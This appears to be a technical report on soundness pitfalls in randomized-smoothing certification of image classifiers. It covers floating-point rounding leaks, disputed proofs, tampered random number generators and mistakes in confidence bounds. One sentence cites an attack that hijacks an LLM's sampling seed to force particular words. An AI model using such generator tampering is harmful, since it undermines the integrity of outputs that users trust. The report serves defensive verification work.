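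The certificate describes F with the rounding and clipping in front, which is a slightly different classifier from F alone. *Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification* (2026) makes the same point about sound recordings. If a program clips or rescales the noisy waveform, the radius applies to the network together with that step, and reporting only the radius leaves it unclear which classifier is covered. Anyone who certifies with the threshold sampler therefore has to keep the rounding and clipping in the deployed product.

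The nine-line program's new radius of 0.6 corresponds to a lower bound of about 0.885, so some grid values must still fail the test around 210/255. The classifier is as odd as before, but it now receives values from the same grid at 0 as at 210/255, so its votes at one point limit its votes at the other. Voráček and Hein report that the counterexamples for M, their classifier with false certificates on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, also fall outside the new certified regions.

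The published pseudocode works on the 0–1 scale, adding noise of j/255 to a pixel value of i/255, and most such fractions have no exact binary form. In single precision, 1/255 plus 2/255 comes out one unit in the last place above the stored value of 3/255. If a program carried out this addition literally, a noisy value at level 3 would have different last bits depending on whether the pixel started at 1 or at 3, which would reintroduce the leak. Adding whole numbers and converting to the 0–1 scale afterwards prevents this, because each level then has only one stored value.

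### Speed and accuracy

Voráček and Hein tested the method on a single Tesla V100 graphics processor, using networks that other researchers had trained with ordinary noise. Calculating the thresholds took about four minutes for CIFAR-10 and six for ImageNet on one processor core. After that, almost all of the extra time is spent drawing the noise. The program can avoid most of this by drawing one set of noise values and reusing it for every test image.

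| Time per image | Standard smoothing | Threshold sampler, shared noise | Threshold sampler, fresh noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 100,000 copies | 9.82 s | 9.87 s | 31.70 s |
| ImageNet, 10,000 copies | 8.65 s | 8.67 s | 129 s |

With fresh noise for every image, certification takes about three times as long on CIFAR-10 and fifteen times as long on ImageNet. The ImageNet run uses a tenth as many noisy copies per image but still draws about five times as many random numbers, and the extra time grows roughly in proportion. Voráček and Hein attribute the slowdown to the implementation. The thresholds are sorted, so a binary search finds the right one in about a dozen comparisons, and optimised code could probably remove much of the extra time.

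The times for shared noise come from a program that draws a batch of noise and uses it on every test image before drawing the next batch. A simpler version saves the noise to files and reloads it for each image. This version took 10.47 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 12.36 on ImageNet, but Voráček and Hein only had to change two lines of existing code and add one class.

As the previous section mentioned, the certified accuracy hardly changes. This table gives the share of test images that each method certified with the correct class at noise level 0.5, for one network on each dataset:

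| Certified radius | CIFAR-10, standard | CIFAR-10, threshold sampler | ImageNet, standard | ImageNet, threshold sampler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.6% | 70.8% | 58.1% | 58.0% |
| 0.5 | 50.2% | 50.2% | 48.6% | 48.4% |
| 1.0 | 33.8% | 33.8% | 37.7% | 37.8% |
| 1.5 | 17.4% | 17.4% | 27.0% | 26.8% |

The CIFAR-10 figures cover 500 images, so a difference of 0.2 points is a single image. Such a small difference is about what one would expect, because rounding moves a value by at most half an intensity step, while noise of 0.5 typically moves it by more than a hundred steps. The margin was also wide, at 6 times the full brightness range for CIFAR-10 and 12 times for ImageNet. A smaller margin might reduce accuracy, but it would not make the certificates false, because the clipping is part of the certified classifier.

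Given these results, there is little reason to use ordinary noise on 8-bit images, but practice does not seem to have changed much. *ARQ* (2024), a method for compressing networks while preserving their certified robustness, still describes smoothing with ordinary Gaussian noise. No extensions of the threshold sampler seem to have appeared in 2025 or 2026.

### What shared noise does to the failure probability

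Sharing noise between images does not weaken the guarantee for any one of them. Each certificate still has at most a 0.001 chance of being based on an unlucky sample. Over 10,000 images, the expected number of such certificates is at most ten, because expected values add whether or not the events are independent.

Sharing noise across images changes how the failures cluster. With fresh noise for each of 10,000 images, about ten failures would be typical if every image had the full 0.001 chance, and a hundred would be almost impossible. With shared noise, one unrepresentative sample can affect many images at once. In the extreme case, all 10,000 certificates would fail together once in a thousand runs, and none would fail in the others. Voráček and Hein note that the literature does not require failures to be independent. That is correct for the guarantee as usually stated, but any error bar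 for the whole test set has to account for the dependence.

Someone who wants all 10,000 certificates to hold at once can divide the failure probability allowed for each by 10,000, which works however the certificates depend on one another. With 100,000 unanimous votes, this lowers the largest possible radius only modestly, from 3.81σ to about 3.60σ.

Noise that someone knows in advance is a more serious danger. The confidence bound assumes that the draws are independent of the classifier and the image. If an agency saved one set of noise values to a file and used it for years, a vendor who obtained the file could train a classifier to do well on those values. The agency should draw new noise after the vendor hands over the classifier, and can then use the same noise for all the test images.

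### Inputs that are not on a grid

The single table works because pixel intensities are whole numbers on the same grid as the rounded noisy values. If the original image used multiples of 1/255 but the noisy image were rounded to multiples of 1/256, the offset between the grids would change from one intensity to the next, and the table would need 256 times as many integrals.

For inputs that can be any real number, such as sensor readings, the offset can take any value. The program could calculate new thresholds for each coordinate of each input. Voráček and Hein point out that this gives the largest radius the theorem allows but would be slow for large inputs. Rounding the noisy values to only two levels would reduce the work to one integral per coordinate, but the classifier would receive much less information.

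The method that takes less computation is to round the input x to the nearest grid point x′, certify x′ with the usual table, and subtract the distance between x and x′ from the certified radius r. If the classifier gives the same answer everywhere within r of x′, it also gives that answer everywhere within r − ‖x − x′‖ of x.

For an input with 3,072 coordinates and a grid spacing of 1/1000, rounding moves each coordinate by at most 1/2000, so the input moves by a distance of at most √3072/2000, or about 0.028. Voráček and Hein give 0.055, twice what their formula yields. The larger number is still the right amount to subtract from the radius if the deployed system rounds every input before smoothing, because rounding can then also move an attacker's input by up to 0.028, and the radius has to cover both moves. A finer grid reduces the loss but needs a longer table.

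Work on differential privacy may offer another route. Haney, Desfontaines and colleagues (2022), in *Precision-based attacks and interval refining*, describe a way to draw Laplace noise that is equivalent to an exact draw rounded once to a floating-point number. They say it can also be used for Gaussian noise. A smoothing program could use this method to draw the noisy value x + ε directly from a normal distribution centred on x. It would then need no grid for its inputs, because the rounding would again depend only on x + ε, as the theorem requires.

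### Integer-only smoothing and its disputed proof

Lin, Lou and colleagues proposed a smoothing method that uses no floating-point arithmetic in *Integer-arithmetic-only Certified Robustness for Quantized Neural Networks* (2021), two years before the threshold sampler appeared at a conference. They wanted it to run fast on phones and other small devices, some of which can only calculate with integers. They compressed the network's weights and activations to 8-bit integers and added integer noise.

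On a desktop processor, their method took 55.8 seconds per CIFAR-10 image, compared with 194.4 seconds for ordinary smoothing. On Caltech-101, a set of larger photographs, it took 29.5 seconds instead of 159.9. Certified accuracy was similar, though slightly lower in a few cases. Voráček and Hein object that the method does not cover some modern architectures, such as transformers.

The noise comes from the discrete Gaussian distribution, which gives each whole number n a probability proportional to exp(−n²/2σ²). This differs slightly from rounded normal noise. At a noise level of one step (σ = 1), the discrete Gaussian gives 0 a probability of 39.9%, compared with 38.3% for rounded normal noise, and gives 2 a probability of 5.4%, compared with 6.1%. *The Discrete Gaussian for Differential Privacy* (2020) describes an exact sampler that needs only random bits. Lin and colleagues needed more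 than three minutes to sample noise for a batch of 32 × 32 images, so they drew the noise for training in advance.

The discrete Gaussian is not a rounded version of normal noise, so the usual theorem does not cover it, and Lin and colleagues needed a new one. They replace Φ⁻¹ in the original argument with the inverse distribution function of the discrete Gaussian. In their proof, they use this inverse to describe the worst-case region for a class probability p, and state that noise falls into the region with probability exactly p.

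Voráček and Hein argue that this cannot be true. The cumulative distribution function of a discrete distribution rises in jumps, so its inverse gives the same value for many different probabilities. At a noise level of one step, every p between about 0.70 and 0.94 gives the same region, but the noise cannot fall into that region with a probability of both 0.75 and 0.90.

They also point out that the discrete inverse allows only whole multiples of σ as radii. At a noise level of one step, the possible radii are 0, 1, 2 and so on, but an attack that changes two pixels by one step each has length √2. The certificates are still valid, but coarse.

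The proof also assumes that the noise along any direction of attack has the same distribution as a single pixel's noise. This is true of normal noise but not of discrete noise. Along the diagonal between two pixels, for example, the possible values of discrete noise are multiples of 1/√2 instead of whole numbers.

Lin and colleagues do not seem to have published a reply. The error is probably small in practice, because a noise level of 0.12 on the 0–1 scale is about 31 intensity steps, and at that level the discrete Gaussian and the normal distribution nearly coincide. The printed algorithm also uses the ordinary Φ⁻¹, which would avoid the coarse radii, but the proof does not cover that version. A sound proof may be possible through differential privacy, where the discrete Gaussian has well-established guarantees. Lin and colleagues mention this approach but reject it because it gives smaller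 radii.

They had also considered rounding ordinary noise, but rejected it because drawing the noise takes floating-point operations and because they thought the rounding error was too hard to account for in a proof. The threshold sampler addresses both concerns. Once another computer has prepared the table, sampling needs only integer comparisons and additions, and the original theorem covers the rounding without a new proof. An integer-only network could use the sampler directly.

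### Trying every noise value

Smoothing can also certify an input without random draws. *Improved, Deterministic Smoothing for L_1 Certified Robustness* (Levine and Feizi, 2021) describes a method that runs the network on every possible noise value and counts the votes exactly. The method certifies a radius in L1 distance, the sum of the absolute changes in all coordinates.

The method picks a split point for each pixel and replaces the pixel's value with the middle of the side it lies on, instead of adding noise to it. The network therefore receives only the information about which side of the split the pixel is on. If the split is at 0.6, a pixel of 0.2 becomes 0.3 and a pixel of 0.9 becomes 0.8. The split can also lie above 1, in which case the pixel always becomes 0.5. Two versions of a pixel give the network different inputs only if the split falls between them.

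On 8-bit images, Levine and Feizi place the splits halfway between neighbouring intensity levels. If the splits range from 0 to 2λ, where λ sets the strength of the noise, each one has 2λ × 255 possible positions. Independent splits for 3,072 pixels would have too many combinations to try. But the proof adds up the chances that the individual pixels change, and this sum is a valid bound even if the splits depend on one another. A single number can therefore set all the splits, with a fixed offset for each pixel, and the program only has to try that number's 2λ × 255 possible values.

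The certificate comes from counting votes. Changing one pixel by one intensity step affects at most one run, because only one split position lies between neighbouring levels. An attack of t steps in total therefore changes at most t votes. Each changed vote can reduce the winner's lead over another class by two, so the answer is safe as long as the lead is more than 2t. A lead of 1,000 votes protects against any attack of up to 499 steps, an L1 radius of about 1.96.

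The certificate involves no sampling, so it has no failure probability and needs neither Φ⁻¹ nor a confidence bound. Rounding also can't change the result when the program compares a pixel with a split, because the two are always at least half a step apart. The certificate still relies on the network giving the same answer each time it receives the same input.

At the strongest noise tested, certification takes about 3,090 runs instead of the usual 100,000. Certifying a CIFAR-10 image took 0.41 seconds, compared with 13.44 seconds for the best earlier L1 method, which samples uniform noise. Certified accuracy at an L1 radius of 4 was also higher, at 36% compared with 27%.

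These L1 radii are not comparable with the L2 radii elsewhere in this report. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by the same amount gives an L1 distance about 55 times as large as the L2 distance, so an L1 radius of 4 guarantees an L2 radius of only about 0.07. Levine and Feizi left open whether their approach extends to other distances. They mention a deterministic method for L2, but its running time grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions, and its inventors doubted it would scale to ImageNet.

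## Checking the random number generator and the Gaussian sampler

Smoothing certificates, apart from those of exhaustive methods like Levine and Feizi's, depend on random bits, which usually come from a deterministic program. If the program is faulty or someone has tampered with it, the votes follow the wrong distribution and the radius can be too large, even if the classifier and proof are flawless. The threshold sampler removes the Gaussian sampler as a source of error, but Voráček and Hein still have to assume a fair coin.

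### From bits to Gaussian noise

A pseudorandom generator turns a starting number, the seed, into a long stream of integers that look random. The same seed always gives the same stream. NumPy's *Bit generators* lists PCG64 as the default generator in NumPy, the standard Python library for numerical work. PCG64 stores a 128-bit number, its state, and makes each draw in two steps:

1. Multiply the state by a fixed constant, add another constant, and keep the last 128 bits as the new state.
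2. Combine the upper and lower halves of the state bit by bit, and rotate the resulting 64 bits by a number of places that the state's top six bits determine.

PyTorch uses a generator called Philox, which runs a counter through a block cipher. Its designers deliberately weakened the cipher for speed.

The sampler then converts these integers into normal noise. NumPy's newer functions use the Ziggurat method, which covers the bell curve with 256 horizontal layers of equal area. Each sample usually needs only one 64-bit integer. The lowest 8 bits (the index bits) choose a layer, and the ninth (the sign bit) makes the noise positive or negative. The other 55 (the distribution bits) choose a position between the centre of the layer and its edge.

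Most positions lie under the curve, and the sampler returns them at once. Near the edge of a layer, a corner sticks out beyond the curve, so the sampler draws another random number to decide whether to keep the position or start again. A separate routine handles the far tail. Jin, McMurtry and colleagues (2021) found in *Are We There Yet?* that a 128-layer version in Go needs this routine less than 0.1% of the time.

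PyTorch has used a different sampler, the Box-Muller method, which uses a logarithm and trigonometric functions to turn two uniform random numbers into two normal ones. A fault in one library's noise therefore does not necessarily occur in another's.

### The precedent from differential privacy

In differential privacy, the noise must make a published statistic almost equally likely whether or not any one person is in the data. Many systems use Laplace noise, which a program calculates as λ · ln(U) with a random sign, where U is a uniform random number between 0 and 1 and λ sets the amount of noise. *On Significance of the Least Significant Bits For Differential Privacy* (Mironov, 2012) showed that this calculation never produces some floating-point numbers and produces others from several values of U, because most libraries space the possible values of U evenly and the logarithm spreads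 them unevenly.

Suppose the true count is either 0 or 1, and the noise scale λ is 3. Of two neighbouring double-precision numbers near 1.5, one can only come from a count of 0 and the other only from a count of 1, so seeing either number reveals the true count. For the noise levels Mironov plotted, a single answer revealed the count at least 35% of the time. It did so almost 40% of the time even with λ at a million, where the theory allows an observer's confidence to shift by only about one part in a million. Mironov used the leak to reconstruct a database of 18,000 records in fewer than 1,000 queries.

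One obvious repair that fails is to round the noise to a grid before adding it. If two true answers differ by half a grid step, their noisy versions have no values in common, so a single noisy answer reveals which true answer produced it. The threshold sampler avoids this only because pixel intensities lie on the same grid as its noise.

The other repair fills the gaps so that the noise can take every floating-point value. This fails because, near 0, a noisy copy of 0 can take more closely spaced values than a noisy copy of 1, which is also why the certificate at 210/255 fails. Mironov's solution adds the noise first and then rounds the sum to a coarse grid, and Voráček and Hein's repair follows the same order.

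Jin and colleagues extended the attack to Gaussian noise. Almost every Ziggurat output is a whole-number multiple of one of the widths in a published table, so an observer can divide an output by each width and check whether the result is a whole number. On a noisy count from the Go sampler, they could guess at least 76% of the time, with at least 99% accuracy. For older NumPy and PyTorch samplers, they could guess between 1.7% and 92.8% of the time, with at least 89% accuracy.

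In principle, a base classifier could use the same check to recognise noisy copies of a stored image. Voráček and Hein do not present such a classifier, and they think the sampler's errors would be harder to exploit than the rounding in the addition. A sampler can follow the bell curve very closely and still miss many of the values it should produce, so a histogram would not reveal the gaps.

Jin and colleagues also found that some exact samplers for discrete noise take longer to produce large values, so an observer who times the sampler can estimate the noise. This is a serious problem for privacy, but it doesn't affect a robustness certificate, because the noise doesn't need to stay secret after the votes have been collected.

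### Three changes to PCG64

In *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson considered an attacker who controls the random number generator but cannot alter the classifier or the image. The attacker may want the certified radius to be too large, so that the user trusts a fragile answer, or too small, so that the user wastes computation or discards a good answer.

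Cryptography has a precedent. The US National Security Agency promoted Dual EC DRBG, a random number generator with a back door, and it became a standard and the default in a widely used commercial library.

Dahiya and colleagues first replaced the normal noise with other distributions. Uniform noise inflated 35% of the radii by a factor of 1.5 or more, but only 128 of the 374 images that the smoothed classifier had labelled correctly stayed correct. A user would probably notice that. They then made three subtler changes to the PCG64 code inside NumPy:

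- The skewness attack clears some sign bits, which turns negative noise values into positive ones. At the strongest setting (β = 0) it does this to every negative value, and at the weakest (β = 4) to every fifth one.
- The positive-kurtosis attack halves the index in some draws, which selects narrower layers and moves the noise towards zero. It affects every draw at γ = 0 and every fifth draw at γ = 4.
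- The negative-kurtosis attack skews the distribution bits, so that positions near the edge of a layer become more likely. At its strongest setting (α = 1, unrelated to the failure probability), they are up to three times as likely as positions near the centre.

They tested the changes on 500 CIFAR-10 images with Cohen and colleagues' ResNet-110 network, a noise level of 0.25 and a failure probability of 0.001. Each certificate used 10,000 noisy copies of the image, a tenth of the usual number. The table compares the radii with those from the unmodified generator, for images that got the same label both times. The last column gives the p-value of the Shapiro-Wilk test on 5,000 noise values, which is the chance that normal noise would look at least this far from normal.

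| Change to the generator | Radius smaller | Larger, by less than 1.5× | Larger, by 1.5× or more | Largest factor | Normality p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skewness, β = 0 | 24% | 48% | 28% | 81.24 | 3 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |
| Skewness, β = 4 | 34% | 57% | 9% | 18.11 | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Positive kurtosis, γ = 0 | 14% | 60% | 26% | 40.70 | 5 × 10⁻²⁴ |
| Positive kurtosis, γ = 4 | 22% | 71% | 7% | 6.05 | 0.045 |
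| Negative kurtosis, α = 1 | 58% | 39% | 4% | 2.10 | – |

The paper's headline figure, a radius inflated 81 times, comes from the generator that makes all noise positive, which a normality test detects immediately. The figure also gives little information about typical images. With 10,000 samples and a noise level of 0.25, even a unanimous vote gives a radius of only 0.80, so an 81-fold inflation requires a correct radius below 0.01. That means the lower confidence bound was under 52%, and the classifier was close to abstaining on that image.

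The result for γ = 4 is more worrying. This setting inflates only 7% of the radii by a factor of 1.5 or more, and none by more than a factor of about six, but it is much harder to notice because 369 of the 374 images labelled correctly under the unmodified generator kept their labels. The inflation is unlikely to be just variation between two runs with different noise, since the mildest negative-kurtosis setting, which barely changes the noise, increased only about 1% of radii by more than a quarter.

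A certificate with an inflated radius can still be true, because the nearest counterexample may lie outside that radius. Dahiya and colleagues measured radii and did not report searching for counterexamples. They rely on Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet experiments, where an attack succeeded for 17% of images at 1.5 times the certified radius and for 53% at twice the radius. If similar rates held here, an attacker could break the certificates of somewhere around 3% of the images at γ = 4, compared with the 0.1% that the failure probability allows.

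The modified code runs only in programs that draw their noise with NumPy's PCG64. PyTorch uses the Box-Muller method, which has no index or sign bits, so its noise would need a different attack. The skewness and positive-kurtosis changes would barely affect the threshold sampler, because they alter only the lowest nine bits of a 64-bit integer and the sampler's thresholds depend almost entirely on the higher bits. An attacker who knew about the threshold sampler would change the top bit instead.

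### What the tests caught

Dahiya and colleagues ran the 15 randomness tests published by the US standards agency NIST on the raw bits. They ran each test on 1,000 streams of a million bits, and a good generator should pass at least 980 times. Every modified generator failed three of the tests. For γ = 4, only 309 streams passed the frequency test (which counts ones and zeros), 323 passed the cumulative sums test, and 233 passed the runs test. Unmodified PCG64 passed each at least 990 times. The γ = 4 generator passed several other tests, including the one for linear complexity.

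The tests did not detect the attacks in shorter streams. NIST recommends at least 100 bits for these three tests, but pass rates for the two subtlest attacks dropped clearly only above 100,000 bits.

β = 4 and γ = 4 each remove an average of one 1-bit from every ten 64-bit integers, so a million bits contain about 1,560 too few ones, roughly three times the standard deviation of 500. The frequency test rejects a stream when its count of ones is off by more than about 2.6 standard deviations, so about 29% of the million-bit streams should pass, and 30% to 31% did. In a stream of 100 bits, the expected shortage is 0.16 ones against a standard deviation of 5, which is too small to detect.

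Certifying a single image in this experiment took about 31 million noise values, or two billion random bits. The shortage of ones over that many bits would be nearly 140 standard deviations. The program already had enough data to expose the subtlest attack, and counting ones takes almost no computation.

Tests on the finished noise gave mixed results. The Shapiro-Wilk p-value was 0.203 for unmodified PCG64 and 0.045 for γ = 4. The second value passes NIST's threshold of 0.01 but would fail the common threshold of 0.05, and a single sample this close to the threshold is weak evidence. When Dahiya and colleagues repeated the test 1,000 times, γ = 4 fell below the required 980 passes with only 100 noise values per test. They needed 100,000 values per test for all six normality tests to clearly reject every modified generator. At that size, one of the six, the Lilliefors test, also rejected unmodified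 PCG64.

Normality tests such as Shapiro-Wilk check whether the values come from some normal distribution, whatever its mean and standard deviation. A generator that produced perfectly normal noise with half the stated standard deviation σ would pass, but the program would multiply by the stated σ and report twice the correct radius. Checking the mean and standard deviation directly would catch this error. It should also catch γ = 4, which makes the noise roughly 6% too weak. With 31 million values, even an error of 0.1% in the standard deviation would be easy to detect.

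The paper's result for the Mersenne Twister, an older generator that Python still uses, looks like a mistake. The generator failed all 1,000 runs on most of the NIST tests, though it normally does well on them. It outputs 32-bit numbers, and padding them with zeros to fill 64-bit fields would cause failures like these.

### Is PCG64 cryptographically secure?

Dahiya and colleagues wrongly call PCG64 a "NIST certified" and cryptographically secure generator. Melissa O'Neill, who invented the PCG family, says on its website that it is not intended for cryptographic use, and NumPy's *Random sampling* warns that its generators are unsuitable for security purposes.

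A generator is cryptographically secure if nobody with realistic computing power can predict its output or distinguish it from true randomness. PCG64 fails this standard in practice. Bouillaguet, Martinez and Sauvage (2020), in *Practical seed-recovery for the PCG Pseudo-Random Number Generator*, showed how to recover the seed from the output in at most 20,000 hours of processor time, which is less than a day on a thousand cores.

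The confusion probably comes from the test suite's title, which describes it as being for cryptographic applications. *SP 800-22 and GM/T 0005-2012 Tests* (Saarinen, 2022) argues that even the weakest generators pass easily, so passing proves little. NIST (2022) decided to revise SP 800-22 and to reject its use for assessing cryptographic generators. NIST's approved designs are in a separate standard and, according to NIST's *Random Number Generation Using DRBGs*, are based on hash functions and block ciphers, neither of which PCG64 uses.

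The error doesn't affect the attack results, because the modifications would work on any generator that feeds the same sampler. But it would be a poor reason to choose PCG64 for certification.

### What a checker should require

The random bits should come from a cryptographically secure generator. The smoothing theorem allows any base classifier, including one that contains the generator's code and changes its prediction when it detects the generator's output. If the generator is secure and its seed is secret, no classifier of practical size could detect that output.

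The main objection to secure generators is that they are slow, too slow for many machine-learning programs according to Dahiya and colleagues. Egan (2024), in *High-Speed Secure Random Number Generator Co-Processors for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning*, also describes a major gap in their integration with graphics processors. Certification is one of the easier cases. A CIFAR-10 image with 100,000 noisy copies needs about 2.5 gigabytes of random bits, which a modern processor can encrypt in seconds, and the program can reuse the noise for other images. However, a secure generator does not protect the later steps, so an attacker could still clear sign bits after the generator has produced them.

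The checker should test the final noise as well as the raw bits, using the values that go into the certificate rather than a separate small sample. The tests should compare the noise with the exact distribution the theorem assumes, including its mean and standard deviation.

Tests should also check for repeated noise. Suppose a faulty generator produces 1,000 correct Gaussian noise images and then repeats them 100 times. The noise values would pass a normality test, but the program would count 1,000 independent votes as 100,000. If the votes were unanimous, it would report a radius of 3.81σ when the evidence supports only 2.46σ. No set of tests can cover every such pattern, and a malicious generator might produce correct noise whenever it detects a test.

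After the vendor hands over the classifier, the checker should also choose the seed and record it. A vendor who picks the seed can try many and report the best result. With a failure probability of 0.001 per run, trying 1,000 seeds gives up to a 63% chance that at least one run overstates the class probability. NumPy's documentation recommends drawing a 128-bit seed from the operating system's secure random source, which would also work here.

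Recording the seed allows a much stronger check than any statistical test. A second, independently written implementation of the generator must produce exactly the same integers from the same seed, so even one changed bit reveals tampering. This comparison would detect all three attacks on PCG64. With the threshold sampler, the comparison can extend to the noisy images, because every step after the table is prepared uses whole numbers. Ordinary Gaussian samplers are harder to compare because two mathematical libraries may round a logarithm differently. Replaying the run on the same compromised machine would not reveal the tampering, because it would produce the same altered noise.

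The checker therefore needs control over the software that supplies the noise, with fixed versions built from reviewed source code. *One RNG to Rule Them All* (2026) notes that developers often neglect statistical validation of random number generators. Language models are also exposed: *Seed Hijacking of LLM Sampling and Quantum Random Number Defense* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that manipulates a model's generator to force it to choose particular words. If the vendor runs the certification on its own servers, the checker has no control over the noise software. Even on the checker's own machine, reviewed code does not protect against hardware attacks that flip bits in memory or on the way to the graphics processor, or against honest mistakes that the reviewers missed.

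## Collecting votes and bounding the class probability

Once the noise is sound, CERTIFY uses the votes for the candidate class to compute a lower confidence bound on that class's probability. The bound assumes that the votes are independent, that each has the same probability of going to the candidate class, and that the total number of votes is fixed in advance. Most errors at this step violate one of these assumptions.

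### What smoothing requires of the base classifier

The base classifier may be random and may round its internal sums in any way, but each answer must be independent of earlier calls and follow the same distribution in certification and in use.

A random classifier must use fresh randomness in every call. In *Clustered Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Prediction Functions*, Figueiredo, Mathiesen and colleagues (2026) smooth networks with random weights and draw new weights for each noisy copy. Suppose a classifier ignores its input and returns A with probability 60% and B with probability 40%. With a fresh draw for every copy, about 60,000 of 100,000 votes go to A, and the radius is 0.24σ. If the program instead draws once and reuses the result for the whole run, the votes are unanimous. It then has a 40% chance of certifying B with a radius of 3.81σ, although the smoothed classifier returns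 A everywhere.

A classifier that keeps state between calls can cause even worse errors. Voráček and Hein give an example that switches from class 0 to class 1 after a million calls. Certifying an image takes 100,100 calls, so the first nine images all get class 0 with the largest possible radius. After the tenth image, the classifier returns 1 for every input, including the first nine images, unchanged.

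Batch normalisation, a common type of layer that rescales its inputs by their mean and spread, can cause a similar problem by accident. During training it takes both from the current batch, and afterwards it should use stored averages. If the programmer forgets to switch the network out of training mode, every vote depends on the other copies in the batch. In the worst case, all the copies in a batch vote alike. With batches of 1,000, the 100,000 votes then carry no more information than 100 independent ones, and a unanimous result supports a radius of only 1.50σ instead of 3.81σ. In use, the batches may also contain many different pictures instead of copies of one.

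The method of Figueiredo and colleagues has a subtler version of the same requirement. It sorts the network's outputs into clusters built around the input being certified. The guarantee holds only if the system uses the same clusters for every nearby input, so a product that rebuilt them for each new input would lose the guarantee.

Changing the precision or hardware slightly changes the base classifier. The simplest solution is to certify the version that will run in the product, with the same number format, batch size and machine. If the change comes after certification, a method from *Incremental Randomized Smoothing Certification* (2023) can avoid a full new run. The program stores the noise seeds, runs the modified network on the same noisy copies, and counts how often the two networks disagree. From this count it calculates an upper confidence bound ζ on the probability of disagreement.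 The new network's class probability is then at least the old lower bound minus ζ.

Suppose the old lower bound is 0.99 and the two networks agree on 1,000 noisy copies. With a failure probability of 0.001, ζ is about 0.0069. The new lower bound is 0.9831, and the radius shrinks from 2.33σ to 2.12σ. The probability that either bound fails is at most 0.002, whether or not the bounds share noise.

The product also has to collect votes, because nobody can compute the smoothed classifier's output exactly. Cohen and colleagues' PREDICT procedure returns the most common class if its lead over the runner-up is statistically significant and abstains otherwise. On ImageNet it abstained on 12% of images with 100 noisy copies and on 1% with 10,000. An attacker who stays just inside the certified radius may be able to push the top class's share of the votes down to barely above one half. PREDICT would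 then abstain most of the time, even though the certificate is true.

### The Clopper-Pearson bound

Let p be the unknown probability that the base classifier assigns a noisy copy to the candidate class. The number of hits in n votes then follows the binomial distribution B(n, p). After k hits, the Clopper-Pearson bound is the value of p at which a count of k or more has a probability of exactly α:

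P(B(n, p) ≥ k) = α.

The left side increases with p, so for any smaller p, a count this high would be even less likely.

For a fixed true p, let k* be the lowest count at which the bound exceeds p. The bound exceeds p only at counts so high that the chance of reaching them is at most α, so the probability of k* or more hits is at most α. The bound is too high only in that case, so it is valid with probability at least 1 − α.

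*Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (Voráček, 2024) gives an example with two votes and α = 0.05. If neither vote is a hit, the lower bound on the class probability p is 0. If one is, the bound solves 1 − (1 − p)² = 0.05, which gives 0.025. If both are, it solves p² = 0.05, which gives 0.224. When the true p is 0.1, the bound is too high only after two hits, which happens 1% of the time instead of the allowed 5%. When the true p is above 0.224, the bound is never too high.

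If all n votes are hits, the equation becomes pⁿ = α, and the bound is α^(1/n). This bound sets the ceiling on the radius given at the start of the report.

Hoeffding's inequality gives a simpler bound. The chance that the hit rate exceeds the true probability by t or more is at most e^(−2nt²). Setting this equal to α and solving for t gives the margin √(ln(1/α)/(2n)), which the nine-line program with the false certificate subtracts from its hit rate. The table compares the two bounds for unanimous votes and α = 0.001.

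| Votes | Clopper-Pearson bound | Radius | Hoeffding bound | Radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 1.50σ | 0.814 | 0.89σ |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.20σ | 0.981 | 2.08σ |
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 3.81σ | 0.994 | 2.52σ |

Both bounds are sound. Hoeffding's margin is the same for every hit rate, although the count varies much less from run to run when nearly all votes agree. With 100,000 votes and a 60% hit rate, both bounds give a radius of about 0.24σ. But reaching 3.81σ with Hoeffding's bound would take about 720 million unanimous votes.

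CERTIFY assigns all the remaining probability to the runner-up class, but a program can also bound that class separately. This helps when the remaining votes are spread over many classes. In a test by Voráček at noise level 1, it raised the average certified radius from 0.50 to 0.61. The two bounds have to share the failure probability α, because using the full α for each would allow up to 2α in total.

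### Mistakes in calculating the bound

The next table shows how some plausible programming mistakes would change the radius. No erratum or later paper seems to report any of them in published smoothing code.

| Mistake | Hits | Sound radius | Reported radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate used as the bound | 95 of 100 | 1.01σ | 1.64σ |
| Normal approximation | 99 of 100 | 1.35σ | 1.74σ |
| Normal approximation | 100 of 100 | 1.50σ | infinite |
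| α doubled for a one-sided routine | 100,000 of 100,000 | 3.81σ | 3.84σ |
| 0.999 entered as α | 100,000 of 100,000 | 3.81σ | 4.35σ |

The hit rate exceeds the true probability about half the time, so using it as the lower bound raises the failure probability from 0.001 to about 0.5. With many votes, the error in the radius is small. For 99,000 hits in 100,000 votes, the program would report a radius of 2.33σ instead of 2.29σ.

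The normal approximation, the textbook interval, subtracts a multiple of √(h(1 − h)/n) from the hit rate h over n votes. When every vote is a hit, h is 1 and the margin is zero, so the bound is 1. The radius is then infinite because Φ⁻¹(1) is infinite. This can happen with an ordinary classifier. If the true class probability is 0.99, the correct radius is 2.33σ, but 100 votes are all hits in 37% of runs.

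The confusion over α comes from the difference between one-sided and two-sided intervals. Many library routines return a lower and an upper limit, each with a failure probability of α/2. CERTIFY needs only a lower limit, with a failure probability of α. Cohen and colleagues therefore pass 2α to the routine in statsmodels, a Python statistics library, and keep only the lower limit.

Forgetting to double α for a two-sided routine is safe, because it lowers the failure probability from 0.001 to 0.0005 and the largest radius from 3.81σ to 3.79σ. Doubling α for a routine that is already one-sided is unsafe, since the failure probability rises to 0.002. This error is easy to miss because the radius grows by less than 1%.

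Implementers can also easily confuse α with the confidence level, 1 − α. The pseudocode of CERTIFY and the definitions in *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers* (2021) pass the confidence level, 0.999, to the bounding function, but the statsmodels routine expects α. If it receives 0.999, it returns a lower bound close to the hit rate, and that bound is too high almost half the time.

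A few test cases would catch all of these mistakes. For unanimous votes, the computed lower bound should match α^(1/n). For smaller counts, a short script can check the bound by summing the binomial probabilities directly.

### Mistakes in collecting the votes

A program can use the right formula and still break the guarantee if it chooses the candidate class and estimates its probability from the same sample. Suppose two classes each have a probability of one half. The class with more votes becomes the candidate, so the lower bound is wrong if either class gets too many votes, and the failure probability rises from 0.001 to about 0.002. This is roughly the worst case, because CERTIFY abstains unless the bound is above one half.

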